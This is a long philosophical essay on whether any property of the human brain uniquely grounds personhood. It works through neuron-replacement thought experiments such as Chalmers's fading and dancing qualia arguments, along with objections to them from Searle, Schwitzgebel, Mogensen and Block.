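# Whether the human brain has any property that uniquely grounds human personhood

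## What would it mean for a property of the brain to make humans persons?

In ethics, a person is a being with the highest moral standing, one that nobody may kill, own or experiment on just because others would gain from it. Most people assume that ordinary adult humans have this standing and that rabbits do not. Philosophers disagree about what explains the difference. The brain is an obvious place to look, since human thought, feeling and self-awareness all depend on it. Perhaps something in the human brain, such as a kind of tissue or a way of connecting cells, makes humans, and only humans, persons.

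In *Qualitative Experience in Machines*, Lycan (2009) imagines a woman, Henrietta, whose central nervous system a virus is slowly destroying. Surgeons replace her neurons, a few at a time, with tiny electronic devices that do the same work, until none of the original tissue remains. Her intelligence, personality, poetry and reports of what things feel like do not change. If Henrietta is still a person at the end, it seems that neurons cannot have been what made her one. The usual reply is that the devices copied the organisation of her brain, and organisation may matter even if material does not. Both the argument and the reply depend on the meaning of "person", a word with several meanings.

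### Human, person, legal person, same person

A human being is a member of the species *Homo sapiens*, whatever its abilities. That is a biological classification, and no moral conclusion follows from it without further argument.

Personhood in the moral sense is the highest degree of moral status, and all who have it have it equally. According to *Moral Status*, a thing has moral status if moral agents have obligations, for its own sake, about how to treat it. A car has no moral status because nothing can go well or badly for it; the duty not to scratch it is owed to its owner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* describes the core of full moral status as a very stringent presumption against interference, which covers killing, experiments and the direct infliction of suffering. One may not kill a person to save several others, and any pleasure someone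 might take in the killing does not count in its favour. Some philosophers think full moral status also involves strong reasons to help persons and treat them fairly.

Philosophers also use "person" descriptively. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* reports, John Locke applied the word to any intelligent being that can reason, reflect and recognise itself as the same thing at different times. On that usage, any brain property that gives humans reason and reflection makes them persons by definition, but this leaves open why such a being should have a right not to be killed. Here "person" always has the moral sense, and Locke's list of traits is one possible explanation of why humans are persons in that sense.

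A legal person is whatever a legal system treats as a holder of rights and duties, so it need not have a brain. According to Environment Guide's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act*, New Zealand's statute describes the Whanganui River as an indivisible and living whole, from the mountains to the sea, and gives it all the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of a legal person. Legislators can also exclude candidates. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports on a bill to confirm that artificial intelligence cannot be a person in that state. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that states have broad discretion over legal personhood. It also distinguishes "fictional" legal personhood, a practical device, from the kind that suits beings with fundamental rights.

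*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) concludes from the history of emancipation that legal personhood expands in response to "undeniable moral evidence". That conclusion makes sense only if enslaved people were persons before any statute recognised them. So a legislature's decision cannot make someone a person in the moral sense.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the question of what it takes to be a person from the question of what it takes for someone to go on existing. (People who say that a friend is "not the same person" since an accident usually mean something else, that the friend's character has changed.) For all anyone has shown so far, Henrietta's operation might kill her and leave a newcomer in the bed with her memories. The newcomer could still be a person, with as strong a right not to be killed as Henrietta had. The argument about neurons requires only that there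 be a person at the end of the operation, whether or not that person is Henrietta.

Her case separates all four notions. A biologist might deny that the patient still belongs to the species, while her friends insist that she is a person but argue about whether she is their friend. A court would face a question similar to the one in Gervais (2023). *Not Quite Like Us?* examines whether cyborgs can be "natural persons", the legal term for individual human beings as opposed to companies.

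### Grounds, and four tests for them

The ground of personhood is the property that makes a being a person, whereas a sign of personhood is only evidence that a being is one. If a burglar's fingerprints match a suspect's, a court may rightly conclude that the suspect committed the burglary, but having those fingerprints does not make someone the burglar. The burglar could lose every finger, and somebody else could have matching prints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a similar case to distinguish evidence of identity from identity itself. Likewise, human DNA is an excellent sign that a being is a person, but it might not be part of what makes that being a person.

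Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, pose a challenge they call the Difference Test. Anyone who gives one kind of being more moral consideration than another should be able to justify this by pointing to a relevant difference between them. Skin colour and place of birth are not relevant. They also propose that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status, and that a being's body or internal architecture matters only through its effect on those properties.

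If that is right, a brain property could make humans persons only indirectly. The tissue or the wiring would have to produce some mental or social property that confers personhood. Someone who wants to show that neurons are special must then defend two links, and laboratory work on neurons can support only the link from brain to mind. Schwitzgebel and Garza's main evidence for their proposal is that all the well-known modern secular accounts of moral status fit it. This evidence carries limited weight because it concerns only what philosophers have said, and Schwitzgebel and Garza allow that some religious or Aristotelian views may not fit. Still, it puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks that protein matters in itself.

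The question whether the brain has a property that uniquely grounds human personhood breaks into four tests:

- Necessity: must a being have the property in order to be a person?
- Sufficiency: is every being that has it a person?
- Universality: do all humans have it?
- Uniqueness: does nothing else have it?

Whether a property is necessary or sufficient for personhood is an ethical question, but whether it is universal among humans and unique to them is mostly a factual one, settled by studying infants, patients and other animals. Most candidate properties meet some of these four conditions but not others.

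A property can be part of why humans deserve protection without belonging to humans alone. The capacity to feel pain, for example, is far from unique to humans but still morally important. We have a moral reason not to kick a dog that concerns the dog, not only its owner, and we have the same kind of reason not to kick a child. The discovery that dogs feel pain did not make the child's pain matter less. The human genome, by contrast, is found in all humans and nothing else, yet it is hard to say why a sequence of molecules should, by itself, give anyone a right not to be killed.

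Universality is the hardest requirement to meet in practice. The commonsense view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it, grants full moral status to infants and people with severe cognitive impairments, so long as they are capable of consciousness, and denies it to most animals. There is no such agreement about fetuses, permanently unconscious humans or great apes. A demanding property, such as the ability to reason about right and wrong, excludes newborn babies, while an undemanding one includes dogs. The encyclopedia's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* traces the claim that some humans lack full moral status mainly to accounts based on individual attributes. Some philosophers respond by basing personhood on membership of the human kind rather than on anything the individual can do.

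Finally, a property can be unique to humans in a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, humans are the only existing creatures that have it, perhaps through an accident of evolution, even if a Martian or an artificial brain could have it too. In the strong sense, only humans could have it. An imagined operation can challenge only the strong claim.

### The argument against a special substance

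With these distinctions in place, the argument goes as follows.

1. Surgeons could replace each of a person's neurons with a circuit that does the same work.
2. The being that results would keep whatever made the original a person.
3. So whatever made the original a person is not neural material.
4. So humans have no special material that sets them apart as persons.

The closest published argument is Schwitzgebel and Garza's Slippery Slope Argument. It starts by replacing a small part of a person with an artificial one that contributes to their psychology in the same way and doesn't affect the relevant social relationships. They argue that this doesn't reduce the person's rights, any more than an artificial limb does. Enough of these replacements would turn a natural human into a wholly artificial being with the same rights.

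The comparison shows that "does the same work" in premise 1 is ambiguous. Schwitzgebel and Garza count conscious experience as part of psychology, so their replacement parts preserve it by stipulation, and they acknowledge that somebody might deny that such parts are possible. The phrase could include preserving conscious experience, or it could mean only that the circuit responds to the neuron's inputs with the same outputs the neuron would have produced. The stronger meaning makes premise 2 easy to accept but turns premise 1 into a bold claim about what circuits can do. The weaker meaning makes premise 1 more modest but leaves premise 2 in greater need of defense. An argument that relies on the weaker meaning in premise 1 and the stronger one in premise 2 does not establish its conclusion.

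On the thin meaning, premise 1 is a matter for neuroscience and engineering. The relevant evidence concerns what neurons do, how much of it affects other cells, and whether any device could match all of it. A contribution to the online discussion *It's time to say goodbye to functionally equivalent* stresses hidden complexities in the state of a living neuron that its artificial counterparts lack. A reader of Lycan's essay objected that Lycan asks his opponents to explain why living matter should be necessary for consciousness, yet assumes that replacement parts exist without explaining how to build them. The objection is fair. Part of the answer is that the argument requires only that such parts are possible, not that anyone knows how to make them, but the claim that they are possible also needs some support.

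Assessing premise 2 requires philosophy of mind, to determine which mental properties would survive the operation, and ethics, to determine which of them personhood depends on. Behaviour is evidence of which mental properties survive, though not conclusive evidence. Lycan points out that people ordinarily attribute feelings to one another based on behaviour, and that Henrietta's behaviour never changes. Anyone who thinks she has gone "cold and dead inside" must explain what overrides that evidence. Lycan does not claim to have shown that no such explanation exists. In a reply to the essay, the philosopher Douglas Long offers one. He argues that behaviour expresses feeling only because it arises from the needs and concerns of a living creature, so a fully inorganic replica of Henrietta would express nothing.

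Line 3 follows from the premises, since the resulting being has no neurons left. The step to line 4 is less secure. Brains contain other cells besides neurons, and people have bodies, so a defender of special material could claim that personhood depends on whatever the surgeons left in place. The surgeons would then have to replace those parts too, as Lycan suggests they might. A quicker argument for line 4 needs no surgery. Dogs have neurons too, so neural material fails the uniqueness test. The replacement case is meant to show, in addition, that neurons are not necessary for being a person.

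"Special substance" can mean either a kind of matter, such as living nerve tissue, or an immaterial soul. The argument addresses the first sense. Replacing cells with circuits doesn't show whether a soul was present or whether it stayed, so someone who holds that souls make humans persons can accept the surgery without giving up that view.

Even if both premises are true, two tempting conclusions do not follow. The reason lies in the difference between a system's substrate, the physical material it is made of, and its functional organisation, the pattern of causes and effects among its parts, inputs and outputs. A thermostat with a metal strip that bends in the cold and one with a sensor chip have different substrates but share a simple organisation. In both, when the room cools, a switch closes and the boiler starts. Their organisations differ in finer detail because the chip has parts with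 no counterpart in the strip, which is why Henrietta's surgeons must match her brain neuron by neuron.

Some property of the brain may still matter. The surgeons changed the substrate but carefully preserved the organisation. If they had wired the same devices together at random, Henrietta would have died during the operation. If personhood does not require neurons, being made of circuits may not rule it out, but it does not follow that everything made of circuits, such as a pocket calculator, is a person. For a related reason, Schwitzgebel and Garza deliberately claim only that some possible artificial beings would deserve the same consideration as humans, without committing to any particular design.

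### Why consciousness dominates the debate

A state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when someone tastes coffee or has a toothache. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) distinguish consciousness from sentience, which also requires that some experiences feel good or bad to the one who has them. They observe that most participants in the debate over the moral status of artificial systems, believers and sceptics alike, treat sentience as decisive. This view is attractive because, if nothing feels good or bad to a being, it is harder to see how anyone could wrong it.

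The replacement case makes consciousness even more prominent, because Henrietta's experience is the one thing a critic can say disappeared during the operation while everything observable stayed the same. Anyone can check that she can still do sums, keep promises and plan a holiday.

None of this makes consciousness sufficient for personhood. Hardly anyone doubts that pigs are sentient, as Howells-Whitaker and Lazar remark, but this has done little to improve how pigs are treated. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) lists sentience or consciousness, reasoning ability, autonomy and a persistent identity as possible criteria. It leaves open which are necessary, but notes that some experts think sentience or consciousness may be enough. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) take consciousness to be necessary but add that it must be of the right kind, so even a conscious machine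 might not qualify.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar deny that consciousness is necessary for personhood. They adopt the political philosopher John Rawls's view that persons are those with the capacities for a sense of justice and a conception of the good, and they argue that a being could have both without feeling anything. Rawls designed that view to settle who counts as an equal citizen among people who disagree about metaphysics. A critic can accept it for that purpose and still doubt that it explains why killing someone is wrong, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar themselves consider rejecting it a defensible response to their argument. But if they are right, premise 2 could hold even if Henrietta's experience had vanished along with her neurons, because she could still weigh what is fair and pursue a life of her own. On Hoel and Aguirre's view, premise 2 can hold only if she is still conscious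 after the surgery.

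## How does replacing neurons one by one support the claim that material does not matter?

Henrietta's behaviour cannot settle whether she is still conscious after the surgery, because the surgeons chose devices that would keep her behaviour the same. Anyone who thinks her feelings survived needs a further reason to link her behaviour to her feelings. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, looks for such a reason by considering what a patient could feel midway through the operation, when half of the brain is tissue and half is silicon. He argues that the only easily believable answer is that the patient feels exactly what a person with an ordinary brain would feel.

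### From Pylyshyn's chips to Moravec's button

The thought experiment began in a dispute about meaning. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program could never be enough, by itself, for a machine to understand anything. Understanding, in his view, depends on causal powers that brains have and that a computer following the right rules may lack. In *The ‘causal power’ of machines*, a commentary on Searle's argument, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn (1980) imagined chips replacing more and more of the cells in a speaker's brain, each programmed to keep the input-output function of the cell it replaced. If Searle was right, Pylyshyn wrote, the speaker would probably go on talking exactly as before but would "eventually stop meaning anything by it". He found this astonishing and took it as a reason to reject Searle's view.

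Searle complained that Pylyshyn had misread him. He thought it an open empirical question whether silicon could take over the relevant work in a damaged brain, and he had not tried to prove that chips could never understand anything. He denied that having the right program would guarantee success. So even the best-known opponent of thinking computers did not claim that only neurons could do this work.

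Another commentator, John Haugeland, imagined a Chinese speaker whose neurons have a coating that stops them from firing, and a demon who stimulates them as if they had fired. Steven Savitt discussed the demon again in a 1982 article. In 1985 T. Cuda published *Against Neural Chauvinism*, using the title to mock people who think only neurons can support a mind. Chalmers lists both works among the earlier discussions of neural replacement.

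The roboticist Hans Moravec described the operation in *Dualism Through Reductionism* (1986) and again in his book *Mind Children* (1988). The 1986 version has a robot surgeon, a patient whose skull is anaesthetised but whose brain is fully awake, and an empty computer standing by. In a passage that The New York Review of Books quotes, electrodes override the signals of a small part of the nervous system with those of a computer simulation for as long as the patient holds down a button. The patient presses and releases it until satisfied that there is no difference. The surgeon then makes the connection permanent, removes the idle tissue and repeats the process layer by layer until the skull is empty. Moravec (1986) meant this as more than a philosophical illustration, and described such procedures as "real, highly desirable, possibilities for the foreseeable future".

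The button is a poor test of whether experience survives. If the simulation sends the rest of the brain the same signals the tissue would have sent, the patient will report no difference whether or not her experience has changed. Chalmers needed a reason to think she could not be wrong about whether it had changed.

### What has to stay the same

The surgeons must preserve the brain's functional organisation, which Chalmers defines as a number of components, a number of possible states for each component, and a set of dependency relations. These relations specify how each component's state depends on the previous states of all the components and on outside inputs, and how the system's outputs depend on the components' previous states. The definition leaves open what the components and their states physically are.

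A burglar alarm could have the same functional organisation whether it was made of relays, transistors or people. Suppose the alarm has two components. The first is either clear or tripped. It trips when the door opens, and it stays tripped. The second is either silent or sounding, and it sounds if the first was tripped a moment earlier. An electrician could build this alarm from relays or from transistors. Two guards could also do the job if one raised a flag when the door opened and never lowered it, and the other shouted whenever the flag was up.

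Any physical system has many organisations, because one can divide it into larger or smaller parts. At a coarse level, a brain might count as a system of two components, its hemispheres. Plenty of things could match it at that level without having anything like a mind, so Chalmers requires a match at a level fine enough to determine everything the system is able and disposed to do. He thinks the level of single neurons is probably fine enough and that a coarser one might be too. The two systems must also be in corresponding states, since otherwise a sleeping brain could count as a match for a waking one. Two systems that meet both conditions are functional duplicates, which Chalmers calls "functional isomorphs".

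Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance holds that if a system is conscious, any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation has experiences of exactly the same quality. Some philosophers think that such a functional duplicate could have no experiences at all, a possibility known as absent qualia ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red). Ned Block, for instance, pointed out that the people of China could in principle act out the organisation of a brain, and found it bizarre that a group mind should result. Others think that a duplicate might have inverted qualia, meaning experiences of a different kind, so that it sees blue where the original sees red.

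Chalmers responds to Block's example by remarking that it seems just as odd that a hundred billion neurons should produce consciousness, and yet they do. He does not try to counter the example with an intuition of his own. If both sides have only intuitions of this sort, neither can settle the dispute.

The principle concerns whether a duplicate without experience could exist under the actual laws of nature. Chalmers grants that such a duplicate is intelligible, but he notes that a world in which relativity is false is intelligible too, and that this is no evidence against relativity.

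He offers a plausibility argument, not a proof. It is meant to show that anyone who believes in absent or inverted qualia must also accept things that are very hard to believe. Proof is rarely available on this subject, where nobody can even disprove that there is only one conscious being. Mogensen (2025) tries to defeat the argument in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, but still describes it as perhaps the strongest one for the view that consciousness does not require any particular material.

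### The Fading Qualia Argument

Chalmers supposes, for the sake of argument, that a silicon duplicate of a conscious person could lack experience altogether. He calls the duplicate Robot. The person is at a basketball game, surrounded by shouting fans, watching players in bright red and yellow uniforms and perhaps suffering from a throbbing headache. Robot processes the same inputs and behaves in the same way, but experiences nothing.

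A chain of intermediate cases connects the biological brain to the silicon one. In the first, a chip replaces a single neuron. Tiny converters turn the electrical signals and chemical ions that the neuron would have received into a digital signal for the chip, then turn the chip's result back into electrical and chemical outputs. In the next case, a second chip replaces a neighbouring neuron, and a digital link connects the two chips, so they need no converters between them. As the silicon regions grow, biochemistry plays a role in them only at their edges, and by the last case it plays no essential role. Chalmers adds that if the brain's glial cells also contribute, they must be replaced too.

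Every system in the chain is a functional duplicate of the original person. The first has rich experience and the last, by assumption, has none, so experience must disappear along the way, either suddenly or gradually.

If consciousness vanishes all at once as chips replace neurons, then replacing a single neuron ends a whole field of experience. Surgeons could swap that neuron and its chip back and forth, making the patient's experience disappear and return each time. Chalmers finds this close to bizarre. Any particular point for the change, such as 50 or 25 per cent neural, would be arbitrary. The crucial neuron could also be replaced in smaller steps, until swapping a few molecules was enough to end the experience. The laws connecting brains with experience would then contain a sudden jump unlike anything in the other laws of nature.

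One might object that small causes often have large effects, as in the unstable systems studied in nonlinear dynamics. Chalmers answers that the dependence in those systems is steep but still continuous, so intermediate causes would produce intermediate effects. If consciousness worked like that, there would be intermediate cases with intermediate experiences, and consciousness would fade after all.

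The other possibility is that experience fades along the chain. Chalmers considers a system about halfway along, which he calls Joe. Joe still has experiences, but they are faint. Where the original person sees bright red, Joe might see a tepid pink, and many shades that look different to the original look the same to Joe. He hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble and feels the headache as a mild twinge.

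Joe is unaware of any of this. As a functional duplicate, he exclaims about the vivid uniforms and complains about the noise, just as the original does. If judgements depend on how a system functions, he sincerely judges that his experiences are vivid, and he is wrong about nearly everything he feels. Nothing could correct him, because noticing the pink would require a change in his organisation.

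Chalmers argues that such a being is very hard to believe in. Experience fades in ordinary life, for instance when someone is falling asleep, but the person's functioning also changes, and a drowsy man doesn't believe he is wide awake and having intense experiences. A dog presumably has poorer colour experience than a human, but its visual system also distinguishes fewer colours, whereas Joe's distinguishes as many as ever.

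Some people are also badly mistaken about their own experience, such as blind patients who insist that they can see. But these patients have impaired ways of forming beliefs, whereas Joe reasons as well as anyone. So Chalmers needs only the principle that a conscious being whose reasoning is intact cannot be massively mistaken about what it is experiencing. Critics have since questioned even this principle.

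Speaks (2018), in *Fading qualia and dancing qualia*, reduces the argument to two premises:

1. The laws of nature allow absent qualia only if they also allow fading qualia.
2. They do not allow fading qualia.

It follows that they do not allow absent qualia either. This summary leaves out a step. The first premise is true only if qualia cannot disappear suddenly, so the argument depends on both Chalmers's case against jumps in the laws of nature and his case against Joe. Someone who finds an arbitrary threshold more acceptable than Chalmers does can reject the first premise without considering Joe.

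The same reasoning applies to far stranger duplicates. Chalmers imagines tiny people replacing the neurons one by one, which leads to something like Block's China. The tiny people could then double up on their tasks, keeping written records of each component's state, until a single clerk did everything with marks on paper. Chalmers accepts that if the causal organisation were still intact, the whole system would have the original person's experiences, although the clerk would not. A reader who finds this absurd may well conclude that Joe is easier to believe in, and the argument cannot rule out that response because it rests on plausibility.

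### Is it the paradox of the heap?

One objection to Chalmers's neuron-replacement argument is that it reaches a surprising conclusion through many tiny steps, as the sorites paradox does. A million grains of sand make a heap. If taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, then repeating the step enough times implies that a single grain is a heap. Most philosophers blame this paradox on the vagueness of the word "heap".

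Chalmers allows that experience might fade step by step to nothing as neurons are replaced. He objects to the cases in the middle because they would contain rational people who are wrong about everything they feel. He does not rely on the rule that replacing one neuron never turns a conscious being into an unconscious one, applied billions of times. As Mogensen points out, by allowing for gradual fading, Chalmers seems to concede that a single replacement could take someone from an extremely faint experience to none.

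So the charge fails as it stands. It would have more force against Schwitzgebel and Garza's Slippery Slope Argument, which does apply a rule of this kind to one replacement after another, although their stipulation about what the new parts preserve partly protects it. Vagueness could still be a problem for Chalmers in another way. Mogensen's own objection is that there may be no fact about whether the patient is conscious during much of the chain of replacements.

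### Searle's patient

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle returned to the operation that Pylyshyn had used against him and described a more frightening version of its middle stages. As silicon replaces her neurons, the patient finds her conscious experience shrinking. Doctors hold up a red object and ask what she sees. She wants to cry out that she is going blind, but she hears her own voice say, outside her control, that there is a red object in front of her. Eventually her experience disappears entirely, while her outward behaviour remains the same.

 

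Unlike Joe, who has false beliefs about his experience and does not suspect that anything is wrong, Searle's patient has true beliefs that cannot affect what her body does. If her case is possible, experience could fade without the person being mistaken about it, and Chalmers's objection to fading would not apply.

Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could support these new beliefs. Unless one is a very strong kind of dualist, new mental states such as terror, amazement and the wish to cry out must involve some change in how the brain is working, even if the change never shows in behaviour. But the surviving neurons receive the same signals and fire in the same way as they would have without the chips, when they were helping to support thoughts about basketball. The chips can hardly be supporting the new beliefs either, since Searle's story depends on their contributing nothing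 to the patient's mind.

Searle could object that Chalmers assumes beliefs depend on organisation, which is close to what Pylyshyn and Searle disagreed about in 1980. But even if only neurons can support beliefs, the patient now has fewer neurons, and those that remain are doing what they always did. That might explain why she had lost some beliefs, but not how she acquired a horrified new one.

Searle also considers the possibility that the silicon would slowly paralyse the patient or impair her in some other way. Chalmers sets this aside because his principle covers only functional duplicates, and a patient who can no longer move or speak as before is not one. The possibility is still relevant to whether the operation would work.

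### The Dancing Qualia Argument

Even if Joe is impossible, the Fading Qualia Argument cannot rule out that a silicon duplicate has experiences of a different kind from the original's. If the original sees red and the duplicate sees blue, the systems between them might see intermediate colours. None need be badly wrong about their experience, because when they report a difference between two shades, they really do experience one. Chalmers therefore uses the chain in another way.

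Suppose the original person and the silicon duplicate are both looking at an apple, and one has a red experience while the other has a blue one. Replacing the brain 10 per cent at a time produces a series of systems that leads from the original to the duplicate in ten steps. Red and blue are too different to be connected by ten unnoticeable steps, so at least one step must involve a change that a person would notice if she had the experiences on both sides of it. The systems before and after that step differ in no more than a tenth of their material.

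Chalmers supposes that he is one of these systems and calls the other Bill. Where Chalmers has a certain neural circuit, Bill has a silicon one that does the same job. Surgeons build a copy of Bill's silicon circuit and install it in Chalmers's head as a backup, with a switch that determines which circuit drives the rest of the brain. Both circuits can receive inputs all the time, so the idle one stays in step with the active one.

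Installing the backup should change nothing, because it does not yet affect the rest of the brain. When someone flips the switch, Chalmers becomes a system like Bill with a disconnected piece of neural tissue attached. If Bill sees blue, Chalmers must now see blue. When the switch is flipped back, he sees the apple as red again. His experience could alternate between the two colours while he stared at the apple, and he would notice nothing. His organisation is the same as it would have been without the flip, so he is not disposed to gasp. As in the reply to Searle, there is nowhere in the system for a new thought such as "my experience just changed" to occur.

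Chalmers finds this even harder to accept than Joe's case, since the change is large and sudden and the subject is paying full attention. He adds that the molecules in everyone's brain are constantly changing without altering the brain's organisation. If experience depended on such details, people's colour experiences might already be switching back and forth without their knowledge. One would normally dismiss that worry because people notice large changes in their experience, but someone who believes in dancing qualia has given up that reason.

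The same switch can be used to argue against absent qualia. Two neighbouring systems somewhere between vivid experience and none must differ markedly in their experiences, and switching between them would make the patient's experience go from vivid to tepid and back without the patient noticing. In 1995 Chalmers considered this the more convincing of his two arguments, but Mogensen cites a 2010 work in which he ranks the Fading Qualia Argument higher.

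Exchanging a tenth of the brain at a time is a compromise. If the switch exchanged half of the brain, one could say that it created a new person, who would naturally notice no change. But with steps of a tenth, the argument cannot rule out very slight inversions. If nine shades lie between a dark red and a slightly darker one, and neighbouring shades are indistinguishable, we would expect a patient to notice nothing. Chalmers thinks this hardly matters, because such a small difference between duplicates would be uninteresting. Also, if colour experience depends mainly on a small area of the visual cortex, surgeons could exchange that whole area at once.

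The argument also does not rule out that speed affects the quality of experience, because a duplicate that ran much faster or slower than a brain could not share circuits with it. Nor does it rule out that the distant past affects experience, or that experience could be inverted at the edge of the visual field, where the subject is not attending. Chalmers replies that there is little reason to believe any of these. It would be strange, for instance, if experience depended on organisation at the centre of attention and on something else at the edges.

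He says that surgeons could in principle carry out the experiment, but that there would be no point, because we already know the subject will report a constant red. As with Moravec's button, the set-up guarantees the report, so the report cannot show that the experience stayed the same. The argument rests on the prior conviction that a rational person who is paying attention would notice such a change.

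### What would follow

If the arguments succeed, they show that any functional duplicate of a conscious being has the same experiences as that being. The chemistry of neurons would then matter only to the extent that it helps determine the brain's organisation, and in that sense the material would not matter.

The conditional does not imply that silicon duplicates are possible. Mogensen notes that it is consistent with the hypothesis that only neurons, glia and the like could ever have the organisation of a conscious brain. Chalmers says that if silicon could not do what neurons do, silicon systems would be irrelevant to his principle. The conditional also does not apply to a machine that only behaves like a human being, because a duplicate must match the brain's inner pattern of causes as well as its outputs. These arguments do not settle whether a system that produced the same conversation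 by other means would be conscious.

The replacement argument also leaves open what consciousness is. Chalmers calls his position nonreductive functionalism. It holds that, given the laws of nature, the right organisation is enough for experience, but that experience may still be something more than organisation. A physicalist can accept this, and so can a property dualist, who thinks that experiences are non-physical features of physical things.

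In the argument against a special substance, the conditional supports premise 2, the claim that the patient keeps whatever made her a person. On the thinner reading of "does the same work", the surgeons promised only that each circuit would respond as its neuron would have. If organisational invariance holds, her experience survives too, but this doesn't show that experience is what made her a person. The principle applies to dogs as much as to humans. A silicon duplicate of a dog would have all of the dog's experiences, but they would not make it a person. Speaks accordingly says it is a further question whether people would have moral obligations to conscious robots, and whether they would owe robots mentally equivalent to humans the same as they owe humans. Someone who thinks that persons must belong to the human species could accept every step of Chalmers's reasoning and still deny that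 the patient who leaves the operating theatre is a person.

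## Would the person still be conscious at the end of the replacement?

Suppose engineers can build perfect substitutes for neurons, and Henrietta leaves the hospital as a functional duplicate of the woman who arrived. Chalmers concludes that she is conscious, because otherwise there could be someone like Joe, the half-silicon patient who reasons perfectly well but is wrong about nearly everything he feels. Chalmers finds that very hard to believe. Some critics find Joe more plausible than Chalmers does. Others think Henrietta could lose conscious experience without passing through a stage like Joe's.

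### Asking the patient

In 2019 the philosopher Susan Schneider proposed using the operation as a practical test. Some people may one day want a silicon brain because it would last longer and allow backups, and they would want to know beforehand whether it would leave them unconscious. *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (Udell and Schwitzgebel, 2021) reports two reasons for her concern. The differences between carbon and silicon matter enormously to the chemistry of life, so they might also matter to consciousness. Brains also do many things unconsciously, including much of driving a car, and a chip might do all of a brain's work unconsciously.

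In Schneider's Chip Test, surgeons suppress one small region of the brain and let a chip take over. The patient then introspects to judge whether any of her conscious experience has gone. The surgeons stop if she notices a loss and otherwise move on to the next region. The chips pass if the whole brain is replaced with silicon and she has noticed no loss. Each region must be smaller than any that a theory under consideration treats as crucial to consciousness, so that losses would appear gradually. A failure proves less than a pass, since the engineers may simply have made a bad chip.

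Udell and Schwitzgebel argue that the test has an "audience problem". Schneider wants a test because she doesn't trust the word of a patient whose brain is all silicon. But a patient with one region left to replace is almost identical to the all-silicon patient, and it is unclear why the word of one should count for more than the word of the other. People who would believe the all-silicon patient don't need the test, and people who wouldn't should also doubt what the patient reports just before the last replacement.

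This holds on either of the main views of introspection. Some philosophers think introspection cannot go wrong, because a genuine introspective judgement contains the experience it is about. On that view, an unconscious silicon patient is not introspecting, and a doubter must wonder whether the partly silicon patients are. Others think introspection is a fallible way of gathering information about one's own mind, so the doubter must wonder whether it still works in these patients. Making the replacement gradual doesn't remove the doubt, since people sometimes fall into an error more easily in small steps than all at once.

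Udell and Schwitzgebel imagine that the brain has a module for introspection, which sends a signal to other regions and forms a judgement from their responses. Surgeons replace the region that normally produces the feeling of thirst with a chip that does the same work, including responding to the module's signal. Because the module receives the usual response, the patient judges, after careful attention, that she is thirsty, and she would do so whether or not the chip produced any feeling. Introspection is surely more complicated than this, but a more realistic mechanism would still have to rely on signals from the replaced region, and a good substitute sends the rest of the brain the same signals the tissue would have sent.

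The test could still help someone with a narrower worry, for instance that a chip might match a person's behaviour but not the inner organisation that produces it. Replacing the brain piece by piece could reveal a mismatch that nobody would detect from outside.

### Is there anything wrong with Joe?

Chalmers relies on a principle about conscious beings rather than on Joe's word. The principle is that a conscious being who is rational and attentive can judge its own experience roughly correctly. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, replies that a reader who needs the argument is not justified in applying this principle to Joe.

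Such a reader is undecided about Robot, the silicon duplicate at the end of the chain, so she cannot yet trust Robot's claim to see vivid red. Suppose that, of two patients close together near the middle of the chain, the one with more silicon probably feels nothing if Robot feels nothing. She should then distrust that patient as much as she distrusts Robot, and it would be odd for her to be fully confident in his neighbour, who has only slightly fewer chips. She could extend her trust in ordinary people forward along the chain or her distrust of Robot back, and Schwitzgebel sees no clear reason to prefer one to the other.

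Joe's mistake would also have a simple explanation. Schwitzgebel imagines someone with excellent eyesight looking at a red tree through a device that turns red light into green. That person would call the tree green, and the device would explain why. Similarly, if the silicon in Joe's visual system produces only a faint experience of red but sends on the signals that normally accompany a vivid one, we should expect him to mistake the faint experience for a vivid one.

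Chalmers makes an exception to his principle for people whose thinking is disordered, but he denies that it applies to Joe, because Joe's organisation is normal. Ned Block disputes this in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023). According to Mogensen, Block thinks it natural to say that Joe has a pathology, because the processes Joe uses to examine his experience are completely misfiring. Chalmers can deny this only if he assumes that a normal organisation is enough for a healthy mind, which begs the question against anyone who thinks the material also matters.

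A car's fuel gauge presents the same choice. Suppose a mechanic disconnects the float in the tank and wires in a box that always sends the signal for a full tank. One could say that the gauge has no fault, since the needle, dial and wiring all do what they did before, but I think it is more natural to say that it isn't working, because its reading no longer depends on the petrol. Joe resembles the car only if silicon produces less experience than tissue does, and neither side may assume that it does or that it doesn't. Mogensen thinks Block's complaint is understandable, but he wouldn't be surprised if someone found a way to repair the argument, since something strange is clearly going on in Joe's case.

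Joe's condition resembles a real one, Anton syndrome or blindness denial, in which people are blind but believe they can see. Chalmers excludes these patients because their thinking is disordered, like that of someone who believes he is Napoleon. They also confabulate, inventing things to fit the false belief, whereas Joe talks sensibly and draws good inferences. Mogensen replies that Chalmers still has to explain why an unnoticed blindness in Joe would be much harder to accept than a condition that actually exists.

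A blind patient who says she can see cannot describe the picture in front of her, so other people can tell that something is wrong, whereas Joe can describe it perfectly. This difference gives Chalmers only limited help. The syndrome still shows that people can believe they have visual experience when they have none, though it doesn't show that this can happen to someone whose abilities are all intact. On Block's view we should also expect the difference, because the blind patient's brain lacks the visual information and Joe's has it.

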